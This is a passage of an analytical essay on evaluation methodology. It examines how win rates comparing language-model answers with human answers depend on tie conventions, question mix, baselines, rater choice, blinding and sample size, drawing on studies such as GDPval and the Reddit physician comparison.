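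Separate averages can still hide how the aspects combine within an answer. Suppose half of the model answers are readable but wrong and the other half are correct but unreadable, while half of the human answers are both readable and correct and the rest are neither. Each source would score 50% for readability and 50% for correctness, but half of the human answers would be usable and none of the model answers would be. Researchers should therefore also report how many answers are both readable and correct.

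## What a win rate leaves out

To average aspect ratings, researchers have to choose weights and assume that the steps on the rating scale are equal. An overall preference avoids both, but a win rate doesn't show how large the differences between answers were. It also depends on how the researchers counted ties and which questions they asked.

### The size of wins and losses

Suppose a rater scores the model answer and the human answer to each of ten questions, and the scores really do measure utility. The model answer is one point better on seven questions and four points worse on the other three. Its win rate is 70%, but the average difference in score is

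$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 3 \times (-4)}{10} = -0.5$$

Someone who relied on the model for all ten questions would be worse off than someone who relied on the human answers.

If there are no ties, the average difference depends on the win rate $w$, the average size of a win $g$ and the average size of a loss $l$:

$$\text{mean difference} = w\,g - (1 - w)\,l$$

The model answers are better on average only if $l/g$ is less than $w/(1-w)$. At a win rate of 70%, this limit is about 2.3, but in the example the losses are four times as large as the wins. The limit rises to 9 at a win rate of 90% and to 99 at 99%. A high win rate can therefore outweigh ordinary losses, but not a failure hundreds of times as large as a typical win, such as code that deletes a customer's records.

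The win rate can still be the better summary when nobody knows how large the differences are. If a reader counts each four-point loss as only twice as bad as a one-point win is good, the mean difference changes from −0.5 to +0.1, but the win rate stays at 70% because it depends only on which answer scored higher. The win rate is also the right measure when a website can show only one of two answers and its owner wants to show the one that more visitors would choose.

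It works well, too, when somebody checks every answer and can throw away the bad ones. Patwardhan and colleagues used GDPval win rates in this way to estimate how much time professionals would save by trying GPT-5 first and redoing the task themselves if the result wasn't good enough. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. GPT-5 itself needed about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39.0%, so the expected time was

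$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

That saves 44 minutes, or 11%. The professional here starts again whether a deliverable is hopeless or nearly good enough, so a hopeless one takes no more time.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 26% of ratings they judged it unfit for use, and in another 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like an incorrect diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, catastrophic losses made up no more than about 1.8% of its deliverables, or one in 55. The expected saving over 55 tasks is about 40 hours. A single catastrophe that slipped past the reviewer could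 cancel that saving if the damage exceeded the value of those hours.

Rare failures like these should decide which source of answers to use when they are hard to notice, hard to undo and very damaging. A hospital might first rule out any source that recommends dangerous doses more often than its own doctors do, then ask which of the remaining sources people prefer. That requires counting severe failures in both the model's answers and the humans'. GDPval's experts rated only the model's losses, so their ratings don't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the professionals. Such a count can favour the model, as it did when law professors flagged more of their colleagues' answers than the models' as likely to mislead students.

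A win rate doesn't reflect how much better or worse an answer is, which some researchers see as an advantage. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that average scores penalised models that made rare but significant errors, while pairwise comparisons still picked out such models effectively. That helps a developer who is looking for a promising model and can fix its errors before release, but not someone who has to use the model as it is.

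Raters can record the size of a difference with little extra effort by saying whether an answer is slightly or much better. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts from language-model judges. They estimated that detecting a small difference between two models would take about 930 prompts with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of each win, compared with 1,143 for a test that only counts wins. But this reduction depends on treating the steps between verdicts as comparable.

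### Four ways to count ties

The usual formula gives each side half a win for a tie. If $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the numbers of wins, ties and losses for the model answer, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{W + T + L}$$

Three alternatives are common, and the choice between them can matter a great deal. When Xu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow in 2023, the model answer scored higher overall in 11% of responses and the human answer in 54%, leaving 35% tied. The last column of the table shows the figure that two evenly matched sources would get if 35% of comparisons were ties.

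| Convention | Formula | ChatGPT's figure | Figure for an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | $W/(W+T+L)$ | 11% | 32.5% |
| Ties dropped | $W/(W+L)$ | 17% | 50% |
| Ties halved | $(W+T/2)/(W+T+L)$ | 28.5% | 50% |
| Win or tie | $(W+T)/(W+T+L)$ | 46% | 67.5% |

ChatGPT lost to the human answers about five times as often as it won, but a reader who saw only its 46% "win or tie" figure might think it had nearly matched them. The same figure for the human answers is 89%. The two figures add up to 135% because each side gets full credit for every tie.

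ChatGPT is behind under all four conventions, but in a closer contest the choice of convention can seem to change the winner. If a model answer wins 35% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 25%, its win rate is 35% counting only wins, 58% with ties dropped, 55% with each tie counted as half a win, and 75% for "win or tie". Dropping ties and counting them as half a win always put the same side ahead, because both figures exceed 50% exactly when the model has more wins than losses.

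Papers from the last two years use all four:

- *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI systems that carry out research, counts wins only.
- Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties from the main analysis.
- Don-Yehiya and colleagues halve them, as do *ORAV* (2026), a comparison of systems that generate video with sound, and *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents.
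- *Joules-to-GDP* counts a win or a tie as a success, so a tie earns the full value of the task and a loss earns nothing.

GDPval's best-known results, such as the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, also count "win or tie", so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. In the same paper's estimate of time savings, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often a grader rates the model's deliverable better. Win rates from different papers, or from different parts of one paper, are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

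Dropping ties makes the difference between two sources look larger. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, counting each tie as half a win for each source gives a preference margin $1 - t$ times the margin with ties dropped. Lee measured the effect on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 10 percentage points or less, so the margins of close pairs shrink the most proportionally. The 10th-percentile margin, which nine in ten pairs exceeded, fell from 13.3 points with ties dropped to 10.5 with ties halved, and to 9.3 when Lee counted every tie against one of the two models. The number of votes needed to detect the difference reliably rose from 186 to 300 and then 385.

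Lee drops ties to show that even in the best case, many comparisons need more votes than researchers collect, which is a sensible choice for that argument. For a study of model and human answers, counting each tie as half a win for each side seems better, because it keeps 50% as the mark of an even match and doesn't hide how often raters saw no difference.

No win-rate formula can show why two answers tied. Both may be excellent, both may be useless, or the rater may not have been able to tell which was better. CoArena lets people mark both agents' work as unacceptable and records this separately, but counts it as an ordinary tie in the ratings. A model could therefore tie with a human answer on every difficult question without producing anything usable.

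A tie rate of 35% reflects the rating scale as well as the answers, and Xu and colleagues' scale had only five points. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, computed scores rounded to three decimal places produced only 4 ties in 168 comparisons on one benchmark and 6 in 189 on the other.

### The mix of questions

A win rate is an average over questions, so it depends on how many questions of each kind a study includes. The 61.8% preference for model answers that Xu, Song and colleagues found among their experts, for example, is the plain average of the percentages for seven fields. The number of judgments behind each percentage varied from 10 to 45, because some fields had three experts and others had one, and history had 15 questions of this kind instead of 10. Multiplying questions by experts recovers the counts:

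| Field | Judgments | Model answer preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 45 | 11 | 24.4% |
| Biology | 30 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Physics | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Economics | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Chemistry | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Law | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Technology | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 145 | 78 | 53.8% |

The experts preferred the model answer in 53.8% of all judgments, or 59.3% of the time if every question counts equally. Without the history questions, they preferred it in 67% of judgments. These figures are all correct but measure different things. The plain average describes someone who asks equally often about all seven fields, while the 53.8% reflects the judgments that Xu, Song and colleagues happened to collect, nearly a third of which were about history.

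The most useful average is usually one that matches the questions people will actually ask. If a share $s_f$ of a reader's questions falls in field $f$ and the win rate there is $w_f$, the reader's own win rate is

$$\sum_f s_f\,w_f$$

The win rate is 57% for a reader whose questions are half about history and half about economics, and 24% for one who asks only about history. Readers can do this calculation only if the researchers publish the results by field, not just the total. The calculation can't fix thin data, such as the 90% for law, which rests on ten choices by one person.

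The mix of questions can even reverse a comparison between two models when different studies tested them. Suppose one study tests model X mostly on history, another tests model Y mostly on economics, and both compare the model answers with similar human answers:

| | Win rate on history | Win rate on economics | Share of history questions | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
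| Model Y | 30% | 80% | 20% | 70% |

Y has the higher overall win rate even though X does better in both fields. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

GDPval's overall win rate also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Its public set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations, so the smallest occupation counts as much as the largest. *Joules-to-GDP* reweights the same tasks by each sector's share of the economy and each occupation's share of employment within its sector. Task length affects the win rate too. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks that take a professional under two hours and steadily less often as tasks got longer, so a set with more short tasks would have produced higher win rates.

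Preferences sometimes vary more with who is asking than with what they ask about. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 52 models in 116 languages. They found much more agreement among votes in the same language or language family than among all votes. Grok-4 was in the overall top five but came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Grouping the votes by type of task made much less difference.

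Some of the apparent agreement within languages may come from fitting a ranking of dozens of models to small groups of votes, some as small as 50. But random groups of votes showed much less agreement, so language probably does matter. A study of technical answers could therefore carefully break down its results by programming topic and still miss that beginners and experts want opposite things.

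### Several models against one set of human answers

Researchers who test several models often compare each with the same human answers and rank the models by win rate. This ranking can be wrong even if every rater is consistent and every score is accurate. Suppose the human answers to ten questions all have a utility of 3:

| | Questions 1–6 | Question 7 | Questions 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
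| Model X | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model Y | 5 | 2 | 2 |

X beats the human answers on seven questions and Y beats them on six, so X ranks first. But Y beats X on six questions, ties on three and loses on one, and Y's average utility is higher, at 3.8 compared with 3.4. Ranking by wins over the human answers misses this because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

A stranger problem is that preferences can run in circles. Suppose three answers to one question have these scores:

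| | Readability | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A rater who prefers whichever answer is better on more aspects will choose A over B because A is more readable and complete, B over C because B is more readable and relevant, and C over A because C is more complete and relevant. No answer beats both of the others, and each has an average score of 2.

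A group can produce the same cycle even when every member is consistent. For example, one rater might care only about readability, another only about completeness and a third only about relevance. Each would have a clear order of preference, but two of the three could prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this observation to the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull and notes that Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

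If C is the human answer and A and B come from models, A's win rate against C is 33% and B's is 67%. Ranking the models by these win rates alone would put B above A, although two thirds of the raters prefer A to B.

It is easy to make too much of such cycles. They need at least three answers to the same question, so they can't arise in a study of one model and one set of human answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that they become likely as the number of answers grows. In one case it considers, the chance that $n$ answers contain a cycle is at least

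$$1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is about 6% for three answers and 44% for thirty. But the proof assumes that people's preferences are random, and real raters agree with one another a good deal more than that.

Outright cycles seem to be uncommon in real comparisons. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that GPT-4 won more than half the time against each of the other models in the study, even though the votes broke some stricter rules of consistency. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from 20 models. In the groups of three models they examined, its preferences on single prompts formed cycles in about 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the models were similar in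 quality. When they averaged over all the prompts, no cycles remained.

The choice of baseline still affected the rankings. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. The problem is probably less serious than it sounds, because models with nearly equal win rates can swap places for trivial reasons.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues show more clearly when a baseline works badly. They ranked 22 models using each in turn as the baseline, then compared each ranking with one based on every possible pairing. The best baseline, a middling model called Gemma 3 27B, produced a ranking that matched the full one on the order of about 98% of model pairs. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at about 91%. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't help rank the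 others. A baseline that nearly always loses has the same weakness.

As models improve, human answers are likely to become too weak a baseline to tell them apart. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so models that nearly always beat the professionals' work in GDPval will have similar scores, although Patwardhan and colleagues describe the measure as having no upper limit. They recognise that the professionals' work may not always be a suitable baseline and suggest replacing it with stronger models over time, but the win rate would then no longer compare models with people. A win rate against human answers shows whether people prefer a model's answers to a person's. Researchers who want to know which model is best should compare the models directly.

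### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

To turn many pairwise comparisons into one ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a single score $s$. The chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Elo ratings, such as those for GDPval-AA, use the same relationship on a different scale.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions and notes that real data often violate them. Under these assumptions, preferences are never circular, one number captures everything about an answer's quality, and only the difference between two answers' scores affects which one wins. Judgments of different pairs are independent, so it doesn't matter which rater judged which pair.

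The examples above show what happens then. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. X beats the human answers with odds of 7 to 3, and Y with odds of 6 to 4, so the model predicts that X will beat Y with odds of

$$\frac{7/3}{6/4} \approx 1.56$$

or about 61% of the time. In fact Y wins 75% of their comparisons, with ties halved. Adding the direct comparisons between X and Y to the data would correct some of this error. With the three answers in a cycle, more data wouldn't help. The model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although raters divide two to one each time.

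The basic model also doesn't allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the usual remedy, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and two extensions that estimate how often ties occur. In the Rao–Kupper extension, a judge reports a tie when the difference between two scores is below a threshold. The Davidson extension uses a different formula, but in both, ties become more likely as the scores get closer, which matches Lee's finding that ties are most common in close contests.

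The treatment of ties affects the size of a system's lead far more than its rank, which may hardly change. *ORAV* tried all three methods with different choices of which comparisons to include, and its systems ranked in the same order in all 12 combinations.

Despite its assumptions, the Bradley–Terry model is often a reasonable summary when every source has been compared with many of the others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared each of their 20 language models with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.950 for the usual single-baseline method, with both adjusted for answer length. The improvement is small, but the full set of comparisons also lets researchers check whether the predicted win rates match the real ones.

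### Publishing the whole record

Defenders of the win rate can fairly reply that most of these are faults of reporting. Researchers could keep the simple question about which answer is better, add "slightly" and "much" to the possible replies, and publish every count. *ORAV* already publishes the wins, losses and ties for each pair of systems. A similar table for a study of programming answers might look like this, with invented figures:

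| | Model much better | Model slightly better | Tie | Human slightly better | Human much better | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| Explaining concepts | 20 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 75% |
| All questions | 30 | 75 | 40 | 20 | 35 | 62.5% |

The model answers have an overall win rate of 62.5%, but their lead comes entirely from questions about concepts. On debugging questions, they win as often as they lose, but the human answer is much better three times as often as the model answer is. The human answers therefore come out ahead on debugging if a large difference counts for more than a small one, however much more.

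A reader could also apply another convention for ties, or recalculate the result for someone who asks mainly about debugging. Raters do little extra work, since they still make one judgment per pair.

This reply seems right about ties and mostly right about the mix of questions, but it is less convincing about the size of the difference between answers. The rating "much better" covers both an answer that saves the asker an hour and one that prevents the loss of the company's database, so severe failures still need to be counted separately.

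Breaking down the results also leaves fewer judgments in each group. The invented table has 100 comparisons per row, so if each tie counts as half a win, the true win rate for debugging could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 59%. Splitting that row again by the asker's experience would widen the ranges so much that many of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

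## Choosing the human answers, the raters and the number of judgments

The usefulness of a complete record of wins, ties and losses depends on the human answers, the raters and the number of judgments. A model answer that beats a hurried forum post might lose to a specialist's careful reply. A rater who can't read Java has to judge two answers about Java arrays by their prose. With too few judgments, either side can come out ahead by chance.

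### What "better than a human" means

Most studies take their human answers from one of three places, and a win for the model means something different in each case.

| Human answers | What a model's win shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted forum posts | The model beats answers that satisfied the asker | How it does on questions that nobody answered well |
| Volunteers' replies | The model beats what a stranger writes for free | Whether it beats the same person at work |
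| Commissioned expert work | The model beats a paid professional | Whether ordinary askers could ever get such work |

Accepted answers are a fairly demanding standard, because the person who had the problem found them good enough. But they exist only for questions that received a satisfactory reply. When nobody replies, the asker's alternative to the model answer is no answer at all. Xu and colleagues also put the average wait for an acceptable answer on Stack Overflow at more than 13 days, whereas ChatGPT replied at once. Raters who see two finished texts side by side can't take that wait into account.

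Commissioned work, such as the deliverables in GDPval, comes closest to what people usually mean by "better than a human". Its quality still depends on the time, pay and instructions the writers received. A model told to be thorough has an advantage over a professional told to be brief, so both should get the same instructions about length and intended reader.

### Volunteer doctors on Reddit

The best-known comparison with volunteers' answers is from medicine, though its model is now long out of date. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions that a physician had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify their credentials. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and removed phrases such as "I'm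 an artificial intelligence" from its answers. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers in random order.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Replies rated good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Average empathy, out of 5 | 2.15 | 3.65 |

The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgments. This is good evidence that they preferred ChatGPT's answers to the doctors' replies in this sample, but much weaker evidence that they would prefer them to what doctors write to their own patients, when doctors have more time and more responsibility.

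Several critics made this point when the study appeared. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the ethicist Mhairi Aitken argued that replies from real care settings would probably have led to different results. The computer scientist James Davenport added that the doctors knew they were writing in public, while ChatGPT's designers had built it for private conversation. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) suggested telling the chatbot to reply like a Reddit user. That would compare the doctors and ChatGPT more fairly, under the same conditions, but would be less informative about what a patient would get from ChatGPT.

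The length of the answers may also have affected the raters' preferences. Ayers and colleagues found that ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against the longer half of the physicians' replies and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Even these comparisons didn't match answers of equal length, because a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to reach the longest quarter, while most of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. The raters may therefore have rewarded extra information, extra reassurance or just extra words.

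The raters were co-authors of the study, and they did not score accuracy separately. One patient had swallowed a toothpick. The physician replied that it had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT said that a patient without symptoms could safely assume it had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's reply more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's. On a question about a head injury, the raters gave the physician's reply a higher average quality score but again unanimously preferred ChatGPT's, which they had rated far more empathetic.

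Professional answers can produce the opposite result. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians outperformed ChatGPT in answering real questions about drug treatment, even though their median answer was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. The questions and raters also differed from those of Ayers and colleagues, so the better human answers may not fully explain the different result.

Researchers still use Reddit replies as the human standard. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, at least 45% of ratings of physicians' Reddit replies were negative in nine of ten areas. More than 90% of ratings were positive for Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine areas and for GPT-5 in seven. When raters score the human answers this low, a model's win is weak evidence of how it would compare with a competent doctor at work.

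### Comparing two human answers

A study can check its human standard by including some pairs in which people wrote both answers. In Xu, Song and colleagues' study of long answers, discussed earlier, experts preferred a popular Reddit answer to a less popular one 62.4% of the time, and a model answer to a popular human one 61.8% of the time. The model's lead over a popular answer was therefore about as large as that answer's lead over a less popular one, which is easier to picture than 61.8% alone.

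The match is less exact if every judgment counts equally instead of every field. With that weighting, the experts chose the more popular human answer about 74 times out of 115 (64%), compared with 54% for the model answer. The two kinds of pairs also used different questions, so a better control would use the same questions and raters for both.

The control also tests the raters. If they can't tell a good human answer from a poor one, their judgments of the model answer aren't very reliable either. But researchers need an independent reason to think one human answer is better, and votes are only a rough guide. The only technology expert in this study preferred the answer with fewer votes in six cases out of ten.

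If researchers instead pick two professionals' answers at random, neither should win more than half the time on average. These pairs are still useful because they show how much human answers vary. If raters call the model's answer "much better" than a professional's in 20% of comparisons, that result is less impressive when they say the same of one professional's answer over another's just as often. Researchers can also calculate how often each professional beats the others. If some win 70% of the time, a model with a 70% win rate is comparable to a strong professional, which is a more modest claim than "better than humans".

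### What each kind of rater can judge

Experts are the best judges of whether an answer is true and whether it omits something important. They cost more and take longer, although Xu, Song and colleagues paid only $3.25 for each question. Expertise is also narrow, so a specialist in databases may be no better than an ordinary programmer at spotting a mistake about graphics.

Practitioners, the people who do the work an answer is meant to help with, can judge whether they could use the answer. A working Java programmer knows whether a suggested library would be acceptable in a real project, while a professor of programming languages might not. Practitioners are also good judges of how much detail is useful, at least for people with similar experience.

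Crowdworkers can judge whether an answer is easy to follow, whether it addresses the question and whether a quoted source supports a claim. For questions from the general public, they may be better judges of clarity than experts, who can easily forget what beginners don't know. Crowdworkers shouldn't judge technical correctness unless they can check it.

The choice of rater can change the result. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) describes a small study in which 17 rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as physicians' answers, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference. The rheumatologists may have noticed errors that the patients missed. But the patients' view of readability arguably matters most, since the answers were for them.

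Aitken criticised Ayers and colleagues for asking health professionals, and no patients, to judge empathy. Ruben and colleagues partly answered that criticism by giving 65 of the same questions to members of the public, who had to imagine being the patient. Like the health professionals, they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and of higher quality, but people who actually have a frightening symptom might judge the replies differently.

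### Searching and running code

Whether raters should check an answer depends on what the study measures. If it measures correctness, they should search for documentation and run code, because raters who only read will favor answers that merely look right. If it measures which answer people would choose at first sight, raters should not check, because their choices would no longer reflect first impressions. A study of everyday usefulness should let raters make whatever checks people would normally make, in a realistic amount of time.

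Allowing raters to check answers doesn't ensure that they catch the errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the Purdue study, all 12 participants tested code from at least one answer in a programming environment. But they had only about four minutes for each pair, and they still missed many of the incorrect answers.

Raters also need to know what to test. A rater who tries the model answer about arrays with two ordinary arrays will see it work. Only a test with a null array exposes the false sentence. Researchers who care about correctness can prepare such tests and show raters the results, which also gives every rater the same evidence.

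Raters should not use certain sources to check answers. The Purdue and Virginia Tech researchers asked raters not to consult ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. A rater who asks a model to check its own answer may get the same mistake again. This rule is harder to enforce now that search engines put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers may have to supply a fixed set of documentation.

In one good design, raters choose an answer after reading both, then check the facts and choose again. If many switch from the model answer to the human one, presentation partly explains the first result.

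### When raters recognise the model answer

Raters can often identify the model's answer even when its source is hidden. In two 2023 studies, raters picked out ChatGPT's answer in 81% and 86% of cases. The Purdue participants saw both answers in the same font and layout, but ten of the 12 said that language style helped them tell the answers apart, and seven mentioned length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three raters identified 69, 70 and 70 of the chatbot's 70 answers.

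Code on its own seems harder to recognise. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), developers could tell ChatGPT's code from human code only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Showing raters only the code would therefore help blind them to its source, at least for models of that period, but it would remove the explanations that many researchers want to compare.

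How much does recognition matter? The best way to find out is to show people the same text with different labels. Ruben and colleagues did this with the replies from Ayers and colleagues' study, telling some participants that a physician had written the text and others that a chatbot had. These were the average ratings for quality:

| | Called a physician's reply | Called a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
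| ChatGPT wrote it | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| A physician wrote it | 3.22 | 3.10 |

Labeling a reply as a chatbot's work lowered its ratings by 0.12 to 0.25 points. The difference between ChatGPT's replies and the human replies was far larger, at 0.84 to 0.97 points. The label had a larger effect on trust, lowering it by 0.36 points for both kinds of reply, but ChatGPT's replies still scored higher.

The exact size of the effect is in some doubt. Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check, couldn't summarise the question or misremembered the supposed author. This left 978 people who thought they were reading a physician and 476 who thought they were reading a chatbot. If the groups were about equal at the start, the exclusions removed many more people from the chatbot group, and those who remained may have had different attitudes to AI.

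Other experiments also found that labels had modest effects. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice lower for emotional empathy when it was labelled as AI-written (3.08) than when it was labelled as human-written (3.41). The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. AI-written advice scored higher than human-written advice for overall quality, whatever the label.

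Labels can matter more in a close contest. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested judgments of literary style. People chose the AI text 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped, so swapping the labels changed which text won. If the two labels have equally strong effects, true labels lowered the AI text's share by about 7 percentage points compared with no labels. Adding 7 points to ChatGPT's 35% at Purdue would still leave it below half, though programmers may react to labels differently from readers of literature.

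Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of very short stories. However, they split 254 people among three conditions, about 85 in each, and a study of that size would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time. Their result is therefore compatible with the other results.

When blinding fails, researchers sometimes compare raters who recognised the model answer with those who didn't, but this comparison can mislead. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who received no information about authorship rated poems they guessed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they guessed were AI-written, a difference similar to the 0.81-point effect of an explicit label. Their guesses were right only 47.3% of the time, so they can't have been reacting to the true source. A researcher who sees only the guesses and ratings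 can't tell whether people liked poems more because they thought a person wrote them, or guessed that a person wrote them because they liked them.

A cleaner solution is to assign labels at random, so that some raters see true labels, some see false ones and some see none. This measures the label's effect directly, but the researchers need to tell participants the truth afterwards. Another option is to make the answers more alike. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. This removes length as a clue to who wrote the answer, but it also changes the answer. If a model normally gives users 200 words, a study of its 50-word answers doesn't test what users normally get.

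### How many judgments a win rate needs

A study can find no clear winner because it is too small. Lee gives a formula for the number of judgments needed, which can be derived as follows. Suppose the true win rate, excluding ties, is 50% plus a preference margin $d$. If the two sources were equally good, the observed win rate from $n$ independent judgments would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

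A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.960 standard deviations from 50%. This limits false alarms to 5% when the sources are really equal. To have a 90% chance of crossing that line when there is a real difference (90% power), the true win rate must be another 1.282 standard deviations beyond it:

$$d = \frac{1.960 + 1.282}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

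$$n = \frac{3.242^2}{4d^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{d^2}$$

| True win rate | Preference margin, $d$ | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments. Ties add to the total because the formula counts only judgments in which the rater prefers one answer. If 35% of comparisons are ties, a study needs about 1,125 comparisons to get 731 that are not ties.

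The margin above 50% is half the gap between the two sides, and the two are easy to confuse. Ayers and colleagues aimed for 200 questions to have 80% power to detect a split of 45% to 55%, which is a gap of 10 points but a margin of 5. By Lee's formula, 80% power requires about 785 independent judgments for a margin of 5 points and 196 for a margin of 10, so their target seems to fit a split of 40% to 60%. The discrepancy made no difference because ChatGPT's margin was almost 29 points.

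Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena in January 2026. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. But six pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and a typical one of those would need about 506. The 34 pairs probably understate how many judgments are usually needed, since Lee notes that comparisons with a clear winner tended to get more votes. Margins of 10 points or less were more common on a similar website for code, where they made up 41% of comparisons.

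Lee suggests planning a study from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which leads to an estimate that the study needs 731. But with only 50 judgments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. If it is 70%, the study needs only 66 judgments, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. It seems better to decide first on the smallest margin that would matter in practice, then plan the study to detect it.

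The evidence is mixed for Lee's argument that a carefully chosen set of questions produces larger margins than the open-ended ones on Chatbot Arena. For the same pairs of models, results varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, but the median margin among all pairs was smaller there (28.5 points compared with 32.1). Concentrating on the types of question that best separate two models raised the average chance of detecting a difference on MT-Bench only from 6.7% to 8.1% and didn't help on Chatbot Arena. It would also change what the win rate describes, since those questions may not be the ones people usually ask.

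### Why an inconclusive result does not show equality

Suppose a model's answers win 56 of 100 decisive judgments. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. At the lower end the human answers are slightly better, and at the upper end the model wins almost two thirds of the time. So although the difference from 50% isn't statistically significant, this result doesn't show that the model is as good as the human writers.

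To show that two sources are about equal, researchers first have to say how large a difference they would ignore. For example, they might count any win rate between 45% and 55% as equal. The sources then pass an equivalence test if the whole 90% confidence interval (the range of plausible win rates) falls within those limits. If the sources really are equal, a study needs about 1,080 decisive judgments to have a 90% chance of passing this test. Showing that two sources are equal can therefore require far more data than showing that one is clearly better.

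### Clustered judgments

All these numbers assume independent judgments, but raters who judge the same pair of answers tend to agree. If the human answer to one question is dreadful, ten raters will probably all prefer the model answer, and the tenth adds little to the first nine. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

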